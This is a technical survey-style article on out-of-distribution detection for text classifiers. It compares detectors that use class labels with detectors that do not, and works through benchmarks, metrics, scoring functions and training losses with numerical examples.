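# Out-of-distribution detection for text classifiers with and without class labels

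## What is an out-of-distribution text, and where can class labels enter a detector?

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed list of classes. For example, the assistant in a bank's app reads a customer's message and picks one of the intents that its developers prepared, such as checking a balance or reporting a lost card. If a customer asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, no banking intent fits, but the classifier still picks one. It computes a probability for every intent, with the probabilities summing to one, and picks the most probable intent, so the customer may get an answer about card limits. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the same failure with a personal-finance assistant that mistakes a question outside its range for a supported one and gives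 an unrelated reply.

The failure comes from the closed-world assumption that every input belongs to some class in the training data. Real texts often violate this assumption. *A Survey of Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift* (Costache, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the news. Journalists began to write about COVID-19 only after the outbreak of December 2019, so a topic classifier from before that date has to assign their articles to an older topic. The classifier's own confidence is not a reliable warning either. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), a classifier of handwritten digits was given random noise and assigned its chosen digit a probability of 91%.

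A text is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the source and classes in the classifier's training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of identifying OOD texts. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Hendrycks and Gimpel coined the name.

*A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) formally defines OOD texts by class. Training texts carry labels 1 to K, test texts may also belong to a catch-all class K+1, and the detector has to find the texts in that extra class. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) instead defines a text as OOD if it doesn't come from the same distribution as the ID texts. A text that belongs to a known class but is written in an unfamiliar style is OOD only under this second definition. Under both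 definitions, "in-distribution" refers to the task at hand, so medical questions are OOD for the bank even if the language model may have read millions of them during its general training.

Researchers test detectors on a small stock of English datasets, which they combine in different ways:

- CLINC150, from Larson and colleagues: 22,500 short requests to a digital assistant, sorted into 150 intents, plus 1,200 requests that fit none of them.
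- ROSTD, from *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection* (2019) by Gangal, Arora and colleagues: about 4,590 human-written OOD sentences, to set against an existing collection of assistant requests with a dozen intents.
- 20 Newsgroups: about 20,000 posts from 20 online discussion groups, with the group as the class.
- AG News, from *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (2015) by Zhang, Zhao and LeCun: 127,600 titles and descriptions of news articles in four classes, which an earlier version of the work, *Text Understanding from Scratch* (2015), lists as World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech.
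- News Category, from *News Category Dataset* (2022) by Misra: 210,294 headlines with short descriptions from the news site HuffPost, in 42 categories.
- SST-2: short excerpts from film reviews, positive or negative, with an average length of 19 tokens (words or pieces of words) by the count of Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*.
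- IMDB: 50,000 longer film reviews with the same two classes, averaging 230 tokens.

### From text to verdict

A detector first uses an encoder, usually a neural network already trained on large amounts of general text, to turn the message into a list of numbers, its representation. A scoring function then turns the representation into a single number, the OOD score, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. Lang and colleagues write the first two steps as f(x) = d(g(x)), where g is the encoder and d the scoring function. Suppose the OOD score is the distance to the closest banking message in the training data, and the threshold is 0.6. If the question about medicines scores 0.9, the assistant passes the customer to a human. Some detectors have no separate encoder and take the score straight from a language model, by measuring how badly it predicts the text.

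Papers differ on whether a high score means ID or OOD. Distances rise as a text becomes more unusual, while confidence falls. Chen and colleagues flip the sign of distances so that a high score means ID, whereas Lang and colleagues use a high score to mean OOD. The choice doesn't affect which texts are flagged as OOD, but a reader who misses it will misinterpret the formulas.

The threshold is hard to set because, as Costache and colleagues point out, developers do not know what share of future inputs will belong to unknown classes. They usually choose it using ID texts alone, picking the value that accepts a high share of them, typically 95%. This fixes the share of ID texts that the detector wrongly rejects but does not guarantee how many OOD texts it will catch.

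### Where class labels come in

Class labels can enter a detector at four points: deciding which texts count as in-distribution (ID), training the encoder, computing the score, and tuning the settings.

Developers decide what counts as ID before anyone builds a detector. In CLINC150, "send a text to mom saying i'm on my way" is in scope and "create a contact labeled mom" is not, because the list of 150 intents includes sending texts but not creating contacts. If the developers added an intent for creating contacts, the same request would become ID. People who write OOD examples therefore need to know the classes. Gangal and colleagues showed their writers five examples from every intent, then had two new annotators judge each sentence again. Even with such care, it is hard to write queries that fall outside every class. Only about 69% of the queries that Larson and colleagues collected with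 prompts aimed at out-of-scope topics were out of scope.

Other benchmarks hold out whole classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained on 15 of the 20 newsgroups and treated the remaining 5 as OOD. Uppaal and colleagues divided News Category by hand and kept near-duplicates such as "Arts" and "Arts & Culture" on the same side. In all these cases, the class labels define the boundary between in-distribution and OOD texts, even if the detector never sees a label and must find that boundary from the texts alone.

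The most visible use of labels is in training the encoder. A pre-trained encoder has learned only from general text. Developers often fine-tune it, which means training it further on the ID texts, normally to predict each text's class. They can also train it further without labels, by having it predict masked words in the ID texts.

A detector's score may use class labels even if its encoder was trained without them. One common score is the distance from a text to the nearest class mean, and computing those means requires sorting the training texts by label. Chen and colleagues and Uppaal and colleagues both use this score with a pre-trained encoder. Uppaal and colleagues call their approach "zero-shot", meaning that they leave the encoder's parameters unchanged. The term can mislead, since a zero-shot detector in this sense may still use every label in the training set. Their alternative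 score, the distance to the k-th nearest training text, uses no labels.

| Detector | Labels train the encoder | Labels enter the score | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest training texts, pre-trained encoder | no | no | label-blind |
| Distance to the nearest class mean, pre-trained encoder | no | yes | label-aware |
| Distance to the nearest training texts, encoder fine-tuned with labels | yes | no | label-aware |
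| Highest class probability of a fine-tuned classifier | yes | yes | label-aware |

A label-aware detector, then, uses the class labels of ID texts somewhere, and a label-blind detector is fitted on the texts alone.

Class labels can also enter a detector when its settings are tuned. Chen and colleagues evaluate their classifier after each pass through the training data and keep the version that does best on ID validation texts, so the labels help to choose the encoder a second time. Tuning can also introduce information about OOD texts. Larson and colleagues chose the threshold with the best validation score, treating "out of scope" as a separate class, and their validation data include 100 out-of-scope queries. A detector tuned this way has used examples of the kind of text it is supposed to detect without them.

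### What developers have to work with

Lang and colleagues sort detectors into three groups by the data available to build them: labelled ID texts and OOD examples, labelled ID texts only, or unlabelled ID texts only.

Training a classifier on OOD examples helps it detect OOD texts only to a limited extent. Larson and colleagues trained BERT, a widely used pre-trained encoder, with an extra class for out-of-scope queries and 100 examples of it. The model assigned 96.9% of the in-scope test queries to the right intent but recognised only 40.3% of the out-of-scope ones. With 250 out-of-scope examples, it recognised 59.2%. Lang and colleagues argue that a small sample of OOD texts is biased because language allows endless combinations, so a detector that learns from it may generalise badly to other OOD texts.

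Asking whether class labels help means comparing detectors built on labelled ID texts with detectors built on ID texts alone, in both cases without OOD examples. Lang and colleagues remark that work on language rarely investigates the setting without labels, which is essentially the older problem of anomaly detection. A detector that doesn't use labels is useful when there are none, but anyone who has trained a classifier already has them, and has reason to ignore them only if the resulting detector performs better or requires fewer resources.

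### Kinds of shift

OOD texts can differ from ID texts in several ways, and the usefulness of labels may depend on which. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) splits the representation of a text into semantic and background features. Semantic features correlate with the label; in a sentiment task, these are words like "best". Background features, φ_b, such as "movie" in the same task, have the same distribution whatever the label y is: p(φ_b | y) = p(φ_b).

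In a semantic shift, the OOD texts come from the same domain as the ID texts but belong to classes that the classifier never saw. Arora and colleagues mention a flight-booking system that receives a request for meal vouchers. In a background shift, the classes stay the same but the source, style, length or topic changes, as when a classifier of film reviews from IMDB receives book reviews from GoodReads. In a cross-task shift, both change because the OOD texts come from a dataset for another task, as when a classifier of newsgroup posts receives texts from RTE, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

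The division between the two shifts is an idealisation. Misra found that the length of the short descriptions in News Category varies by category. Length is a typical background feature, so splitting the dataset by class probably shifts the background a little too. Arora and colleagues accept that the two shifts can occur together, and classify each pair of datasets by the more prominent one. They leave out cross-task shift because, they argue, users usually know what a system is for.

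It is also debatable whether a detector should flag a background shift at all. In the experiments of Arora and colleagues, a classifier trained on SST-2 scored 93.8% on SST-2 and 94.4% on Yelp business reviews, so rejecting the Yelp reviews would have discarded mostly correct answers. But a sentence-pair classifier trained on SNLI fell from 90.1% on SNLI to 67.5% on RTE. Chen and colleagues defend rejection as the cautious policy where mistakes are serious. That seems right for a hospital but doubtful for a site that sorts reviews, and a detector's score on a background-shift benchmark does not show whether rejection is the right policy for a particular use.

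Papers use different names for these shifts. Chen and colleagues call background shift "non-semantic shift". Uppaal and colleagues use "semantic shift" for 20 Newsgroups (ID) against RTE (OOD), which Chen and colleagues would call cross-task, and "same-domain shift" for new classes from the same source. Grouping these last two cases under "semantic shift" would hide a large difference in detector performance. Using a pre-trained encoder, distances to class means, and a threshold that accepts 95% of ID texts, Uppaal and colleagues wrongly accepted none of the RTE texts but 93.9% of the texts from unseen News Category classes.

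### Measuring a detector

Three measures recur, and we can compute them by hand on a toy example. In the example, a detector gives each text a distance, with higher distances for stranger texts. The distances of twenty ID texts are the whole numbers from 1 to 20, and those of five OOD texts are 8.5, 18.5, 19.5, 25 and 30.

| Score of the OOD text | ID texts with a lower score | Accepted as ID at a threshold of 19 |
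|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | 8 | yes |
| 18.5 | 18 | yes |
| 19.5 | 19 | no |
| 25 | 20 | no |
| 30 | 20 | no |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector ranks a random ID text as more in-distribution than a random OOD text. Twenty ID texts and five OOD texts make 100 pairs. The detector ranks 8, 18, 19, 20 and 20 ID texts above the five OOD texts respectively, so it orders 85 pairs correctly and its AUROC is 85%. Random guessing gives 50%. AUROC doesn't require a threshold, and Hendrycks and Gimpel note that it is the same whichever group is treated as the positive class.

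FPR95 is the share of OOD texts that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID texts, so lower is better. Here, 95% is 19 of the 20 ID texts, which puts the threshold at 19. The detector then accepts two of the five OOD texts, so FPR95 is 40%. FPR95 is closer than AUROC to what a deployed system does. It is also harsher, because a detector with a respectable AUROC can still accept a large share of OOD texts.

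Some papers define FPR95, which they may call FAR95, with the roles of ID and OOD texts swapped. Arora and colleagues measure the share of ID texts the detector wrongly flags once it has caught 95% of the OOD texts. In the toy example, with the same scores as before, that means catching all five OOD texts, so the threshold drops below 8.5, twelve of the twenty ID texts are flagged, and the figure becomes 60%. Gangal and colleagues word their definition as the fraction of flagged texts that are really ID. Taken literally, that gives 12 out of 17, or 71%.

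AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on which class is positive. With OOD as positive, the list runs from the strangest text down, and precision at each point is the share of texts so far that are OOD. At the five OOD texts, precision is 1/1, 2/2, 3/4, 4/6 and 5/17. Averaging these values, a standard way to compute the area, gives 74%. With ID as positive, the same procedure from the other end of the list gives 95%. Random guessing would give about 20% and 80%, the shares of OOD and ID texts in the data. AUPR therefore also depends on the mix of texts. If every ID text appeared twice, AUROC and FPR95 would not change, but AUPR with OOD as positive would fall to 65%.

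On real data, AUPR can vary greatly depending on whether ID or OOD is the positive class. With IMDB as ID and the much smaller SST-2 test set as OOD, Uppaal and colleagues report that one fine-tuned detector had an AUPR of 99.4% with ID as the positive class and 14.7% with OOD as the positive class. Its AUROC was 86.5%.

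## How do detectors that use class labels work?

Most label-aware detectors begin as ordinary classifiers. Developers label texts from every class they want to support and fine-tune a pre-trained encoder on them. The detector then usually computes the OOD score from either the trained network's output, which compares the classes, or the layer just before the output, which holds the text's representation. In their survey, Lang and colleagues call these approaches output-based and feature-based detection.

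### What labelled training does to the encoder

Suppose the banking assistant has only three intents: lost card, balance and transfer. One training text is "my card has gone missing", with the label "lost card". The encoder turns it into a vector h of several hundred numbers, which papers call its features. The classifier's last layer holds one vector w_j for each class j and multiplies it with h, which gives one number per class, f_j = w_j · h. (Many classifiers also add a constant for each class.) These numbers are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

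p_j = exp(f_j) / Σ_k exp(f_k)

The next step uses the label to compute the loss. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability given to the labelled class y. Suppose the label is "lost card", the first of the three intents, and the logits are (1.2, 1.0, 0.9). The probabilities are then 39%, 32% and 29%, and the loss is 0.94. Training adjusts the network to raise the first logit and lower the other two. The size of the gradient for each logit is the gap between its probability and its target, which is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The gaps here are 0.61 for "lost card" and 0.32 and 0.29 for the others. These adjustments move the features h towards the vector of their own class and away from the other class vectors.

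After many such steps, texts with the same label gather in one region even if their wording differs, and the logits for the text about the missing card may reach (5, 1, 0). The probability of "lost card" is now 98%, and the push on its logit has shrunk to 0.02. Once the right class is well ahead, cross-entropy pushes a text's logits very little. Lin and Xu (2019) object in *Deep Unknown Intent Detection with Margin Loss* that cross-entropy doesn't require compact classes or wide gaps between them, both of which would make unfamiliar texts easier to spot.

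In practice, a large encoder may largely group texts by class and separate the classes anyway. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues, 2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT that learned from more text, on CLINC150. It compared the directions of vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average similarity was 0.96 between texts and their class means, and about 0 between the means of different classes. For a smaller convolutional network trained on the same labels, the average similarity between class means was 0.35.

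### Scores from the classifier's output

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the simplest score, the maximum softmax probability. A text looks OOD if even its most probable class has a low probability, so the OOD score is 1 − max p_j. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed an alternative for image classifiers, the energy, which uses the same logits:

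E = −log Σ_j exp(f_j)

A higher energy suggests an OOD input. The table gives both scores for the two sets of logits above and for a third set, made by subtracting 3 from each logit in the first set.

| Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 1, 0) | 97.6% | −5.02 |
| (1.2, 1.0, 0.9) | 39.1% | −2.14 |
| (2, −2, −3) | 97.6% | −2.02 |

The first text is more in-distribution than the second by both scores, but the scores differ on the third. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so subtracting 3 from all of them leaves the softmax score unchanged but raises the energy by 3, to about the level of the undecided text. Liu and colleagues show that the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the energy plus the highest logit. In the first row, −5.02 + 5 = −0.02, which is the logarithm of 0.976. Training on labels tends to lower the energy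 of ID inputs and raise their highest logit, so the two changes partly cancel in the softmax score. In one example from their experiments, an ID image and an OOD image had softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

Neither score needs a label for the text it judges. Labels contribute the classes themselves and the training of each w_j.

An OOD text can still produce the first pattern, (5, 1, 0), because cross-entropy is computed only on ID texts and does not directly constrain the logits of other texts. The network learns whatever features separate the three intents, and a mention of a card may be enough to separate "lost card" from the other two. A question about whether the bank sells birthday cards could then get a high first logit, and the classifier must choose one of the three intents. Softmax turns a gap of 4 between two logits into a large difference in probability,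 making one class about 55 times as probable as the other. If h doubles in length without changing direction, the logits become (10, 2, 0) and the top probability rises to 99.96%, although the text may now lie further from all the training data.

Classifiers often assign high confidence to OOD texts. In the newsgroup experiment of Hendrycks and Gimpel, posts from the five held-out groups received an average maximum probability of 65%, whereas an even spread over the 15 known classes would give 7%. Energy accounts for a shift shared by all the logits, but it cannot distinguish an OOD text from an ID text with the same logits. If the question about birthday cards produces (5, 1, 0), its energy is −5.02, the same as for the missing card.

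### Scores from the features

The features hold information that the output discards. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used them to score images by Mahalanobis distance, and Podolskiy and colleagues applied the method to intent detection with transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT and RoBERTa. Developers use the labels to compute the mean μ_c of each class and one covariance matrix S, which describes how texts spread around their own class means. The OOD score is the squared distance to the closest class mean:

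d(x) = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

For example, if a class has a mean of (0, 0) and two uncorrelated features with variances of 4 and 0.25, a text at (3, 0) scores 9/4 = 2.25 and one at (0, 3) scores 9/0.25 = 36. Both are three units from the mean, but the second text scores higher because texts of this class vary less along the second feature.

Lee and colleagues justify the score by linking it to softmax. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution (a multidimensional bell curve) with its own mean and a shared covariance, the probability of each class given h has exactly the form of a softmax classifier. When we expand the squared distances, the term hᵀS⁻¹h is the same for every class, so it cancels when we compare classes. That term grows as a text moves away from the centre of the feature space in any direction. It doesn't affect which class wins, but it is needed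 for detection, and the Mahalanobis distance includes it.

Sharing one covariance matrix is also necessary in practice. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) points out that a covariance matrix estimated from fewer examples than there are features is rank-deficient, so it has no inverse. CLINC150 has 100 training texts per intent, while the standard BERT encoder produces 768 features. Pooling all 15,000 texts solves the problem, but it assumes that every intent's features spread in the same way.

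Podolskiy and colleagues found that replacing the softmax score with this distance lowered FPR95 on CLINC150 from 12.5% to 7.3%, with the same kind of fine-tuned RoBERTa encoder. The out-of-scope texts that the detector still accepted were often close in meaning to a known intent. For example, it accepted "read my friend's text message", although the intent in CLINC150 covers only sending texts. Some apparent errors came from the labels, such as a request for today's weather forecast that is marked out of scope even though the dataset has a weather intent.

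The Gaussian assumption is doubtful. In *KNN-Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Domain Intent Classification*, Zhou, Liu and Qiu (2022) ran a normality test on each feature dimension of an encoder trained with labels and kept the 128 dimensions that looked most normal. On average, only 57% of these passed the test on CLINC150, and 21% on StackOverflow, a set of programming questions in 20 classes. The distance can still rank inputs usefully if the assumption is wrong, but these results are a reason to try scores that don't assume a particular distribution.

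One such score is the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded a text's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are. Lin and Xu use it in three steps:

- The reachability distance from text A to a neighbour B is the larger of two numbers: the distance between them, and the distance from B to its own k-th nearest neighbour.
- The local density of A, lrd(A), is 1 divided by the average reachability distance from A to its k nearest neighbours.
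- The local outlier factor of A is the average of lrd(B)/lrd(A) over those neighbours.

A local outlier factor near 1 means that a text lies in a region about as dense as its neighbours' regions, and a higher factor suggests that the text is OOD. Suppose each text has a single numerical feature, the ID texts lie at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and k, the number of neighbours used, is 2. A new text at 7 has a factor of 2.33. If the ID texts instead lie at 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12, a new text at 15 has a factor of only 1.33. Both new texts are three units from their nearest neighbour, but the second has a lower factor because the ID texts around it are also three units apart.

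The formula contains no class labels, so labels affect the score only through the features. *A Post-processing Method for Detecting Unknown Intent of Dialogue System*, a 2020 paper, applies the factor to the hidden layer before the logits on the grounds that this layer holds more high-level semantic information. The score therefore depends heavily on how training has arranged the classes.

### Losses that use labels to arrange the space

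Lin and Xu replaced ordinary cross-entropy with the large margin cosine loss, a method from face recognition. It scales the features and class vectors to length 1, so that each logit becomes the cosine of the angle between them, cos θ_j. It then subtracts a margin m from the cosine of the labelled class and multiplies all the values by a constant s before applying softmax:

L = −log( exp(s(cos θ_y − m)) / ( exp(s(cos θ_y − m)) + Σ_{j≠y} exp(s cos θ_j) ) )

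The label determines which class has the margin subtracted from its cosine. Lin and Xu set the scale s to 30 and the margin m to 0.35. If a text has a cosine of 0.8 with its own class and 0.6 with one rival, the loss without a margin is 0.002, so the text has almost no further effect on training. With the margin, the first cosine counts as 0.45, the loss rises to 4.5, and training continues to pull the text towards its class.

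How much the margin loss helps seems to depend on the classes. Lin and Xu treated about half of the intents in each dataset as known and measured F1, which combines precision and recall, on the unknown ones. With the local outlier factor as the score, the margin loss raised F1 from 69.4% to 84.1% on SNIPS, a voice-assistant dataset with seven varied intents. On ATIS, where all the intents concern air travel, F1 rose only from 61.8% to 63.4%. Lin and Xu suggest that the known and unknown intents in ATIS overlap in meaning.

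Contrastive losses compare texts with one another instead of with class vectors. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, developed the labelled version for images. For a text i in a training batch, let P(i) be the other texts with the same label, z the features scaled to length 1, and τ a constant called the temperature. The loss is:

L_i = −(1/|P(i)|) Σ_{p∈P(i)} log( exp(z_i · z_p / τ) / Σ_{a≠i} exp(z_i · z_a / τ) )

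The numerator lowers the loss when a text is similar to another of the same class, and the denominator raises it when the text is similar to the rest of the batch. Labels are used only to choose P(i). In the label-free version of the loss, the only positive partner is an altered copy of the same input, and everything else in the batch counts as a negative, even if it belongs to the same class. Suppose "my card has gone missing" has a similarity of 0.6 to "someone stole my card" and 0.4 to "how much is in my account", and τ is 0.3. If "someone stole my card" is the positive partner, the loss is 0.41. If a labelling error made the account question the positive partner instead, the loss would be 1.08, and training would pull the wrong pair together.

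Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, applied this loss to OOD detection and also proposed a margin-based version. They reason that texts from other known classes can stand in for the OOD texts missing during training, so an encoder that separates known classes widely should also separate unknown ones. They call the method "unsupervised" because it uses no OOD texts, but it is label-aware because it uses the label of every training text.

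Zhou, Liu and Chen argue that the supervised contrastive loss barely changes the features once same-class pairs are sufficiently more similar than other pairs. Their margin-based loss uses squared distances between unscaled features. For each text, the first term is the average squared distance to texts of its own class, which makes classes compact. The second is the average of max(0, ξ − ‖h_i − h_n‖²) over texts n from other classes, where ξ is the largest squared distance between any two same-class texts in the batch. If ξ is 4, a pair from different classes at a squared distance of 3 contributes 1 to this average, and a pair at 6 contributes 0. Labels therefore determine both the margin ξ and which pairs the loss pulls together or pushes apart. Zhou, Liu and Chen add this loss, multiplied by a weight, to ordinary cross-entropy so that the network still learns to classify.

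Zhou, Liu and Chen's results only partly support this reasoning. With Mahalanobis distance as the score and texts from other tasks as the OOD data, the margin-based loss reduced average FPR95 from 7.3% to 1.7%, but the supervised contrastive loss raised it to 10.5%. When they instead held out one class of the same dataset as OOD, no method reached an AUROC of 80%. With the softmax score, the margin-based loss slightly lowered average AUROC, from 94.1% to 93.0%, so a loss that improves detection with distances does not necessarily improve detection with class probabilities.

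Zhou, Liu and Qiu question the aim of making classes compact. An intent may consist of several separate groups of phrasings, with OOD texts in the gaps between them. Pulling the whole class together closes those gaps and can leave an OOD text surrounded by ID texts. Their kNN-contrastive loss therefore pulls each text only towards its k nearest neighbours within its class:

L_i = −(1/k) Σ_j log( exp(z_i · z_j / τ) / ( exp(z_i · z_j / τ) + Σ_n exp(z_i · z_n / τ) ) )

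Here, j runs over those k neighbours and n over texts from other classes. The labels restrict the neighbours to texts of the same class and identify the negatives. Same-class texts outside the nearest k do not appear in the formula, so the loss neither attracts nor repels them directly. In the paper's plot of the learned features, the "vaccines" intent of CLINC150 formed three clusters with k = 5 and two with k = 15.

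With the local outlier factor as the score, the new method reached an F1 of 76.4% on out-of-scope texts in CLINC150, against 70.1% for an earlier method with the supervised contrastive loss. It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the neighbours, because the new method also keeps a queue of several thousand recent representations to supply more negatives. Zhou, Liu and Qiu suppose that the queue explains the improvement. Varying k from about 20 to 80 changed the result by at most a point or two.

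All these contrastive losses are harder to use when there are many classes. With 150 equally common intents and a random batch of 32 texts, about 81% of texts have no same-class partner in the batch, so there is nothing to pull them towards. A queue is one solution. Wang and Mine (2024), in *One Stone, Four Birds*, instead encode every text twice, with different random parts of the network switched off each time, and treat the two results as partners with the same label. Their system keeps the supervised contrastive loss and a simple distance-based detector but drops cross-entropy. They report better OOD detection than earlier methods, whereas Zhou, Liu and Chen found no general benefit from the same loss without such copies. The copies may explain the difference, but the two studies also use different kinds of OOD text.

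Labels can also help create training examples for an extra OOD class. Some methods replace phrases in ID texts or mix the features of texts from different classes, and label the results as OOD. These OOD labels are often wrong. Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Soft Labels for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection*, had crowd workers check 1,000 texts made by replacing phrases and found that up to 39% still expressed a known intent. They therefore divide each artificial example's label among several classes, according to the labels of its neighbours in a space trained with the supervised contrastive loss. Their first estimate assigns 11% of the label to OOD and divides the other 89% according to the neighbours. If 60% of the neighbours' weight belongs to "lost card" and 40% to OOD, the label becomes 53% "lost card" and 47% OOD. They then refine this estimate with the classifier's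 predictions.

### One model for two tasks, and the price of labels

The main practical advantage of a label-aware detector is that the same model can also classify the texts it accepts. The bank needs to know that a message is in scope and that it concerns a lost card. A softmax or energy score takes almost no computation beyond the classifier's own, and a feature-based score adds only a distance calculation. The nearest class mean can also replace the output layer. Lee and colleagues found that it classified images about as accurately as softmax. Wang and Mine likewise classify intents by nearest neighbours, using the same encoder as their detector.

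Improving detection does not have to reduce classification accuracy. Zhou, Liu and Chen found that accuracy with the margin-based loss stayed within 0.3 percentage points of accuracy with ordinary fine-tuning on all four datasets. It fell from 96.4% to 96.3% on SST-2 and rose from 93.6% to 93.9% on 20 Newsgroups.

Detectors that use class labels need a labelled dataset. CLINC150 has 15,000 labelled training texts for 150 intents, and Banking, a dataset of customer queries to a bank, has 9,003 for 77. Fewer texts may be enough. When Zhou, Liu and Qiu trained with 50 texts per CLINC150 intent instead of 100, F1 fell only from 76.4% to 75.7% on out-of-scope texts and from 92.6% to 91.9% on known intents. Each new intent requires more labelled examples, but a distance-based detector can add one without retraining its encoder. Lee and colleagues did this for images by computing the mean of the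 new class and updating the shared covariance.

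## How do detectors work without any class labels?

A label-blind detector learns from ID texts alone. Suppose the bank has a log of 10,000 customer messages that nobody has sorted into intents. Its developers can still train a language model on the messages, draw a boundary around their representations, train a network to recognise altered messages, or store the messages and measure how far each new one is from them. All four methods test whether a text resembles the log as a whole, without any information about which differences between messages matter to the classifier.

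### Predicting the words

A language model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it. Developers train one on the ID texts, starting either from random values or from a pre-trained model such as GPT-2, and the only training signal is the next token. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole text, but long texts have tiny products even if their wording is ordinary. Detectors therefore usually average over the T tokens of a text and use the perplexity:

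PPL(x) = exp( −(1/T) Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) )

Suppose a model trained on the bank's log gives the three words of "block my card" probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. Their product is 0.02, and the perplexity is the cube root of 1/0.02, or about 3.7. If the words of "feed my cat" have probabilities of 0.01, 0.4 and 0.002, the perplexity is 50, which suggests the text is OOD.

Masked language models such as BERT offer a similar score, based on how badly the model predicts hidden tokens. In *Self-Supervised Losses for One-Class Textual Anomaly Detection*, Mai, Davies and Griffin (2022) fine-tuned BERT on next-token prediction and on masked prediction, then tested whether it could tell ID sentences from copies with shuffled words. Shuffling blocks of four words is harder to detect than shuffling single words because it keeps more of the original order. Switching from single words to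 blocks lowered AUROC by 4% for next-token prediction and 11% for masked prediction. Mai and colleagues attribute the difference to next-token models scoring every token.

Perplexity averages over all the words, so common phrasing can hide the few words that make a text OOD. If "feed" and "cat" in "can you please tell me how to feed my cat" have a probability of 0.01 each and the other eight words 0.5 each, the perplexity is only 4.4. If each word in the terse banking message "mortgage overpayment penalty" has a probability of 0.05, its perplexity is 20, so the detector ranks the cat question as the more typical banking text.

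Repetition also lowers perplexity, since a phrase that has just occurred is easy to predict. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on sentence pairs often assigned higher likelihood to artificial pairs than to genuine ones. AUROC was 19.6% when the first sentence ended with "and true is true" repeated five times, and 4.5% when the two sentences were nearly identical except for a word in one and its opposite in the other. Both figures are far below the 50% expected by chance.

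*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) proposed a correction that uses a second language model, the background model, to measure how common a text's surface features are. In one comparison on images, the correction raised AUROC from 9.5% to 93.1%. Gangal and colleagues adapted it to text. They train the main model M on the ID texts. They train the background model B on the same texts after replacing each word, with a probability of one half, by a random word. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, and a low value suggests an OOD text:

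log LR(x) = Σ_t [ log p_M(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) − log p_B(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) ]

Common words remain fairly predictable in the scrambled texts, so their two terms nearly cancel. Suppose B gives the eight common words in the cat question a probability of 0.4 each, compared with 0.5 under M, and gives "feed" and "cat" 0.01 each, the same as M. The question's score is then 8 × log(0.5/0.4), or 1.8. If B gives each word of "mortgage overpayment penalty" only 0.005, compared with 0.05 under M, that message scores 3 × log(0.05/0.005), or 6.9, and now ranks as more in-distribution than the cat question.

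How well the correction works depends on the dataset and on how developers choose the random words. On SNIPS, with some intents held out as OOD, the plain likelihood had an AUROC of 81.7%. The ratio raised it to 94.0% when Gangal and colleagues drew words in proportion to their frequency, and to 90.0% when they drew all words equally often. On ROSTD, the plain likelihood had an AUROC of 95.4%. Drawing words in proportion to the square root of their frequency raised this to 96.4%, but the other two choices lowered it, and all three worsened FPR95. Gangal and colleagues write that the ratio always outperforms the plain likelihood, but their ROSTD results contradict this.

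A label-aware version of the language model receives the class as an extra input. The probability of a text is a weighted sum over the classes, P(x) = Σ_y P(x | y) P(y). Without a background model, the labels raised AUROC from 81.7% to 85.2% on SNIPS and from 95.4% to 97.4% on ROSTD. The background model helped much more than the labels on SNIPS but less on ROSTD. Combining the two gave the best results on both datasets.

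### Drawing a boundary around the embeddings

One-class methods take the texts' representations as input and look for a small region that holds most of them. Support vector data description uses a sphere with centre c and radius R. It minimises

R² + (1/(νn)) Σ_i ξ_i, subject to ‖h_i − c‖² ≤ R² + ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0

where h_i is the representation of the i-th of n training texts, ξ_i measures how far that text lies outside the sphere, and ν is a setting between 0 and 1. Raising R² by a small amount costs that amount, but saves 1/(νn) of it for every text still outside. The sphere therefore stops growing when about νn texts remain outside. With the bank's 10,000 messages and ν = 0.05, that is about 500. The OOD score of a new text is its squared distance from c minus R².

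The one-class support vector machine (one-class SVM) uses a flat surface instead of a sphere. The surface separates the texts from the origin of the space. The two methods are equivalent if they compare texts by cosine similarity.

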